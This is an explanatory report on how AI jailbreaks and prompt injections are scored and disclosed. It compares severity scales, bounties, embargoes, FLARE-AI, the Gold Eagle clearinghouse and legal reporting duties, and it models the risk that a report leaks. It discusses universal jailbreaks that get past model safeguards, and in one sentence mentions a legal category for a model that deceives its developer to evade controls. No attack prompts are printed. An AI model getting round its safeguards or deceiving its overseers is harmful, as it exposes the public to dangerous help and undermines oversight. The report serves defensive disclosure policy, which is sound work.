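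The danger of an attack depends on its harm multiplied by how often it happens. Scores can still be added if each point stands for a multiplication. If one point means twice the danger, the three points from publication mean 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the danger. In the earlier invented example, publication raised attacks from 2 to 30 a month, or 15 times, so each point would have to multiply the danger by about 2.5. Anthropic calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests that it has something like this in mind. A scale of this kind has no natural place for a true zero, and a jailbreak that adds no capability causes no extra harm, however often attackers use it. This is a good mathematical reason for handling zero capability gain by a separate rule.

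A plain sum can still produce bad rankings. A well-known trick that anyone can use but that gives attackers little help might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. A secret method that unlocks everything but takes an expert to find and use would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. If the FMF's ceiling means that no other score may exceed the score for capability gain, the trick falls to 4 and ranks below the secret method, which is more sensible.

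#### Should publication raise the score?

A published jailbreak should score higher when the score guides what a developer fixes first, because more people can use it and each day of delay does more harm. But if companies also used the score to set bounties or repair deadlines, they would reward publication, which private channels are supposed to prevent. A bounty based on the total score would pay a researcher less for keeping a jailbreak private. A company that based its deadlines on the total could leave her jailbreak unfixed for longer, and she could then speed up the repair by publishing.

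The simplest remedy is to base bounties and deadlines on a score that assumes the jailbreak will be published. Embargoed details usually come out eventually, so the developer has to prepare for the higher score anyway. The FMF's separate severity rating would be a rougher substitute, because it leaves out ease of discovery. The researcher's jailbreak has a severity of 6 out of 6 whether or not anyone else knows about it.

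Anthropic's wording on confidentiality also allows two conflicting scores for the same jailbreak. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but one so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full score. The Amazon finding fits both descriptions, since a trusted partner had reported it privately and the prompt was three ordinary words. The full score is the better choice in such cases, because keeping a report confidential does not stop other people from finding the same words. The word "trusted" is another problem, because if the developer decides whom to trust, a stranger's report could score higher than an identical one from a partner.

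#### Should a capability available elsewhere score zero?

The zero rule is based on the sound idea that blocking a jailbreak protects almost nobody if attackers can already get the same help from a free tool. Without such a rule, developers would spend time on embarrassing but harmless findings, and governments might withdraw models over them.

Its weakness is that the score depends on what every other developer does. Suppose the same prompt jailbreaks the assistants of two companies, Alder and Birch, and no other tool offers as much help. If a jailbroken assistant counts as an available tool, each company can score the jailbreak zero by pointing to the other's assistant. The public would then be exposed to a dangerous capability that neither company had to treat as serious. Anthropic avoided this in its June comparison, which looked at what other models would do without a bypass. The scales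 would be safer if they counted only what people can get without a jailbreak.

Even then, weak safeguards at one company would lower everyone's scores. Tom's Hardware cites illegal services and language models with fewer safeguards as examples of existing alternatives. If a developer releases a powerful model that refuses almost nothing, the score for a jailbreak that reaches the same abilities in a careful developer's model drops to zero, although the danger to the public has increased. That score correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but it is misleading as a measure of whether a company's safeguards work. A company could report that every jailbreak found that year was informational, even though its safeguards had failed each time.

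### Developers as their own examiners

The companies that drafted both scales sell the models that the scales will grade. The FMF's six members in June 2026 were all developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony to Congress by its director, Meserole (2026). Resilient Cyber argues that such a framework will face the same doubts as a scoring system run by software vendors for their own products, though it admits that some vendors do run their own. It would prefer that an independent body took over the work, such as the security foundation OWASP, which is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author has an interest in that project as a founding member, as does Anthropic, which is represented in it along with Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies.

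A self-interested grader has the most room to influence the score for capability gain. The grader chooses which other models to compare, which tasks to try and how closely the answers must match, and a score of zero ends the grading. Anthropic's rule that a developer may raise the final level but never lower it is useful, but it doesn't correct original scores that are too low. A developer can also follow the rules without ever raising a level.

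Governments are not neutral graders, as the remarks about Moussouris show. They may also want to keep a jailbreak secret for their own use, much as some have bought software exploits. Two graders who don't answer to each other, such as the developer and CAISI, would be harder to influence than either alone. Each could publish its four scores, with a sentence explaining each score, and keep the prompt private. If one gave the capability gain a 0 and the other a 3, outsiders would at least know where they disagreed.

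Outside testing offers a check that doesn't depend on the companies' scores. In July, FAR.AI published a leaderboard and a minimum standard, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by FAR.AI's method would cost more than $14,200, a lower bound because the search never succeeded. The test took place after Fable 5's return, so it didn't measure the safeguards that the Amazon researchers bypassed. A pass-or-fail standard is cruder than a severity scale, but a developer can't pass it by arguing that other models are just as weak.

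Grok 4.5 did worst of the four newest models on that leaderboard, and its maker, SpaceXAI, was not among the six forum members that Meserole listed. The forum's members will grade jailbreaks of their own models against a baseline that includes Grok, but nobody will be obliged to grade jailbreaks of Grok unless SpaceXAI adopts the framework.

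## Reporting one flaw to every developer it affects

A jailbreak that works on the forum members' models may work on Grok too, but SpaceXAI will learn of it only if somebody tells the company. The finder has to do this, as Barton-Cooper did. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a careful researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations about a flaw like this, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. A less patient researcher may tell only one company.

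*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes findings of this kind as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Coordinating a report requires deciding who receives it, who grades it, who sets the embargo and who may publish. In the biological bounties, the company that runs the bounty decides all four.

### Shared flaws in software

The software security field has dealt with shared flaws for decades and calls the practice multi-party coordination. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Most domain name software had the same weakness. Sixteen experts met privately at Microsoft in March, and the main vendors released their fixes on the same day in July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to guess at the details in public for a month. One of them guessed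 correctly within two weeks, and a security firm that already knew the details then posted an explanation by mistake, but the fixes were already available.

The later disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors, went less well. Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about them in mid-2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and worked out some of the details, so publication came six days early. Intel had warned some large customers but not the US government. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did, as did many smaller cloud companies, which then had to rush to protect their customers.

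Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) aims to publish at the same time as the affected vendors and the person who reported the flaw.

### Proposals for AI

Cattell and colleagues wanted a similar process for AI, but saw that the finder and the developer may not agree that there is a flaw. A developer can dismiss a valid report by using statistics that outsiders can't check to claim that the error rate is normal. A finder can also mislead the public with damning but unrepresentative examples.

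The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure scheme starts with an extended model card, where the developer states the model's intended uses and limits. If many people use the model for something the card doesn't mention, the scope expands to include that use. An automated check helps others reproduce the reported problem. If the reporter and the developer still disagree, an independent panel decides.

Hundreds of people tried a version of this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and a panel settled disputes. The trial showed that the process can work when a developer has agreed to take part, but it did not show how a reluctant company would respond to losing an appeal.

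The scheme suits reports of bias better than reports of universal jailbreaks. People can reasonably argue over whether a hiring tool is unfair, but no developer is likely to claim that helping with a chemical weapon was within its model's intended scope. A panel could still be useful for jailbreaks, because companies often dispute their severity. But every model has its own card, so the panel could rule differently on two developers with the same flaw.

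*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a larger group that included Longpre, proposed handling shared flaws with a standard report form, disclosure programmes that protect finders from legal threats, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

The same year, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* how far cybersecurity methods could help with "safeguard bypasses", their term for attacks such as jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advise a company to define the scope of its disclosure programme clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. Rowe adds in *Disclosure advice for AI system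 developers* that the two bodies want developers to have mature security management first, because developers without it might mishandle the reports.

This is sensible advice for a single company. The two bodies left attacks that transfer between models for further research, along with how to judge severity and how public a programme should be.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave gave more definite answers in August 2026, proposing an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities, and grade every jailbreak on the same scale, with outside specialists judging whether the model's answers are dangerous. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair, and help developers share defences. After the embargo, finders could publish under their own names and collect a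 developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would regularly publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were, and how long each model took to fix.

Those statistics would fill a large gap, but they could also make the clearinghouse hard to sustain. Developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading scale, so a company that disliked its results could withdraw its money and cooperation.

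Including governments would probably cause trouble too. It would prevent surprises like the one Intel gave the US government, but developers have seen a private report lead to Claude Fable 5 being taken off the market within days. They may hesitate to join a system that sends every serious jailbreak to officials unless those officials first agree on how they will respond.

### One report through FLARE-AI

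FLARE-AI comes closest to putting these ideas into practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces it to the 2024 workshop that also led to the proposal for a coordination centre. Suppose the researcher who found Alder's jailbreak has confirmed that it also works on Birch's assistant, and decides to report it through FLARE-AI instead of Alder's bounty.

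The form has eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last question, the form would refuse the report and direct her to the proper authorities. She answers no, yes and no, so the system classifies her report as a vulnerability and shows only the relevant fields.

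She then names both assistants. Contact details are optional but encouraged, so that developers can ask her questions. She must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The form shows her the two companies' policies so that she can identify the rules the answers broke. She describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, rates the harm to individuals and to society separately, and says whether and when she plans to publish.

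In the last step, she downloads the report in a format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI keeps no copy. She can send the file herself or choose recipients from a list where the system has preselected the likely ones, such as Alder, Birch and CERT/CC. In the full design, developers would get all the technical details, and incident databases would get only what is fit for the public.

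CERT/CC would receive the report through VINCE, its online platform for coordinating disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts and a specialist AI security team review the report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE identifier or a public note.

This review matters because the automatic routing depends on what the researcher enters. If the jailbreak also works on a third company's model that she never tested, the form won't send her report to that company. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon, an adviser to the project, expects CERT/CC to check other platforms for the same weakness. But CERT/CC's own reporting form covers vulnerabilities, so its staff may decide that a jailbreak that produces only text is outside their scope. Alder and Birch would then each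 have the report, but nobody would set a common date or press either of them for a fix.

FLARE-AI was also still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. According to Zhu and colleagues, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, the researcher got a file and a list of places to send it. Longpre and colleagues removed confusing wording with the help of security researchers who tested early versions, but they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

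Some of the researchers they consulted feared a flood of reports that differed only by small changes to the prompt, and suggested software that detects reports with similar meanings as well as exact copies. A popular reporting tool would probably need something like this, because an attacker can combine known jailbreak techniques in millions of ways.

### The closed route between companies

A developer that receives a report can pass it on, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it confidentially warned its rivals about an attack. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in leading models.

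There seems to be no public record of how many jailbreaks the members have shared this way or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. A researcher who reports a flaw to one member can't tell whether the other five have heard about it. Companies outside the forum, such as the Chinese developers of several leading open-weight models, can't count on hearing about it at all.

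Competitors who share information may also worry about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between rivals. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers American companies some protection when they exchange cybersecurity information. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even if renewed, it may not cover a jailbreak that produces biological instructions, because that threatens people rather than a computer system.

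### The US government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. It has a different job from the similarly named one Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them and help distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks or safeguards. Under a separate part on AI models, the agencies measure how good a model is at cyberattacks, not how easily someone can get past its safeguards.

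The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. It mainly handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as a first filter that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, so reports made through FLARE-AI and Gold Eagle can reach the same platform. They may soon go to separate platforms. According to a CERT/CC notice, CISA will accept reports only through a new system, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026, while CERT/CC will keep the old portal. A researcher who wants both organisations to act may then have to report twice.

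As with CVE identifiers, a prompt injection that exposes private data probably qualifies, while jailbreaks are more doubtful. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a legal definition of "security vulnerability" that includes anything that could help defeat a "security control". The same law limits security controls to those that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. A model's refusal to explain how to spread a disease protects none of these, so a jailbreak that gets past it defeats a control only in the everyday sense.

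CISA had already set a similar limit in its guide to sharing information about AI security. The guide's summary, *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), lists risks to human life, health, property and the environment as outside the guide's scope. The government clearinghouse therefore probably does not cover the most dangerous jailbreaks unless they also threaten computer systems.

A wider scope would leave Gold Eagle with other problems. The initiative is voluntary and cannot force anyone to fix a flaw, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*. When it launched, the government had not disclosed which companies were taking part or how it would protect the sensitive information they sent.

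The table compares the main schemes with a bounty run by one company.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | Who grades it | Who sets the embargo | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with no end date | The finder, only with consent |
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | The model's developer | The developer, or a panel if they disagree | The developer gets time to respond, as in software | The finder |
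| Coordination centre (2025 proposal) | Everyone affected | Each recipient | The parties, with the centre's help | The finder, after coordination |
| NCSC and AISI principles | The developer that runs the programme | Left open | The developer | Left open |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | The clearinghouse, with specialists | The clearinghouse | The finder, after the embargo |
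| FLARE-AI | Whomever the finder chooses | Each recipient | The finder proposes a date; CERT/CC may coordinate | The finder |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gold Eagle (software only) | Government agencies, then vendors | Government agencies | CISA, with the vendors | CISA, vendors and finder together |

### What the law requires developers to report

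Most legal duties to report apply only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 requires similar reports for high-risk AI systems, normally within 15 days, although the main rules for those systems do not apply yet. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused does not meet this definition.

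California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of leading models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Jailbreaks don't normally fit this exception. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and New York will have the same limit from January 2027.

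The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a duty to report flaws. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, whether or not it has caused serious harm. But the duty applies only once someone is exploiting the flaw, and the Act mostly covers products that people buy or install, so many hosted chatbots may fall outside it. Reports under these laws also go to authorities, and the laws do not require Alder to tell Birch.

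### The risk of leaks

Every additional recipient could leak the report. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so during the embargo, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98^n

This gives 2 per cent for one recipient, about 11 per cent for six and about 33 per cent for twenty.

Whether to risk a leak by telling more developers depends on what would happen if they weren't told. Suppose a jailbreak works on six developers' models. Once it is public, each developer that hasn't fixed its model needs a month to do so and suffers 30 attacks in that time. If the researcher tells only one developer and publishes after three months, the other five suffer 5 × 30 = 150 attacks. If she tells all six at the start, they can all finish before she publishes. A leak would expose all six and lead to 180 attacks, but with an 11 per cent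 chance of a leak, the expected number is only about 20.

With these invented figures, telling every affected developer is better unless each recipient's chance of leaking is about 30 per cent or higher. It is also better than privately telling only one company. If secret attackers hit each of the other five models twice a month, the resulting ten attacks a month would continue indefinitely and exceed the expected harm from a leak in a little over two months.

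Sharing the prompt widely is harder to justify for a jailbreak that unlocks instructions for a weapon, because a single leak could do more damage than hundreds of minor attacks. In that case, only developers whose models are vulnerable to the prompt should receive it. A coordinator could identify them by testing the prompt on each hosted model several times, since the answers vary. The coordinator would need the companies' permission first.

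### Developers that repair at different speeds

If Alder blocks the jailbreak in ten days and Birch needs four months, someone has to decide whose schedule determines the publication date. If the embargo lasts until every company has finished, the slowest one sets the date, and a company that never replies could delay publication indefinitely. A firm 90-day deadline would leave Birch's model exposed for about a month after publication. The developers' uneven progress against Barton-Cooper's jailbreak suggests that differences this large are realistic.

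Hosted models are easier to fix discreetly than software like Linux. When the Linux developers changed their code to protect against Meltdown, anyone could read the changes and wonder what they were for. Alder can update its safeguards without showing anybody the code, and an attacker would notice only by trying a similar prompt before and after the update. Each developer can therefore deploy its fix as soon as it is ready, and the coordinator only has to align the publication dates.

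Smaller companies may still be the last to learn of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues warn that reports designed for automatic processing favour large organisations with the staff to connect their systems. A start-up that built its product on Birch's model might not be on anyone's list of developers to notify.

### Models with no single owner

A coordinator can warn an open-weight model's original developer, the websites that host its files and the cloud companies that run it for customers. To reach everyone who has downloaded a copy, it would have to tell the public. Many people also retrain such models and release their own versions. *Policy Pulse* argues that disclosure programmes have to take these "uncontrolled fine-tunes" into account, and Longpre and colleagues leave the question of flaws that spread through retraining to future work. Their project includes Hugging Face, a large model-sharing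 site, which could at least help identify popular versions of an affected model.

An embargo does little against jailbreaks of a model that attackers have downloaded, since they can keep their old copies. Coordination makes more sense for prompt injection, because the large cloud companies could use a few weeks' notice to add filters that protect most users. The finder could then publish a warning for everyone else. People who run the model themselves would learn of the flaw last, as smaller cloud companies did with Meltdown and Spectre.

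### A store of attacks as a target

A body that collects jailbreaks from every developer would be a target for criminals. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI to keep no reports of its own, but the organisations that receive the reports still have to store them while they work on them. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would securely host shared collections of attacks for training classifiers. A break-in there could do more damage than the theft of the Zardoz archive, since the attacks might work on several of the world's most capable models.

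A clearinghouse could keep its store small. The *Rapid Response* defence needed only one example of each kind of jailbreak, so the clearinghouse could save that example, delete any dangerous answers once a specialist had graded them, and let each developer generate its own training data.

Deleting the examples too would be even safer, but then the clearinghouse couldn't test new models against them. For instance, testing with Barton-Cooper's prompt might have caught the weakness in Gemini 3.1 Pro before Google released the model.
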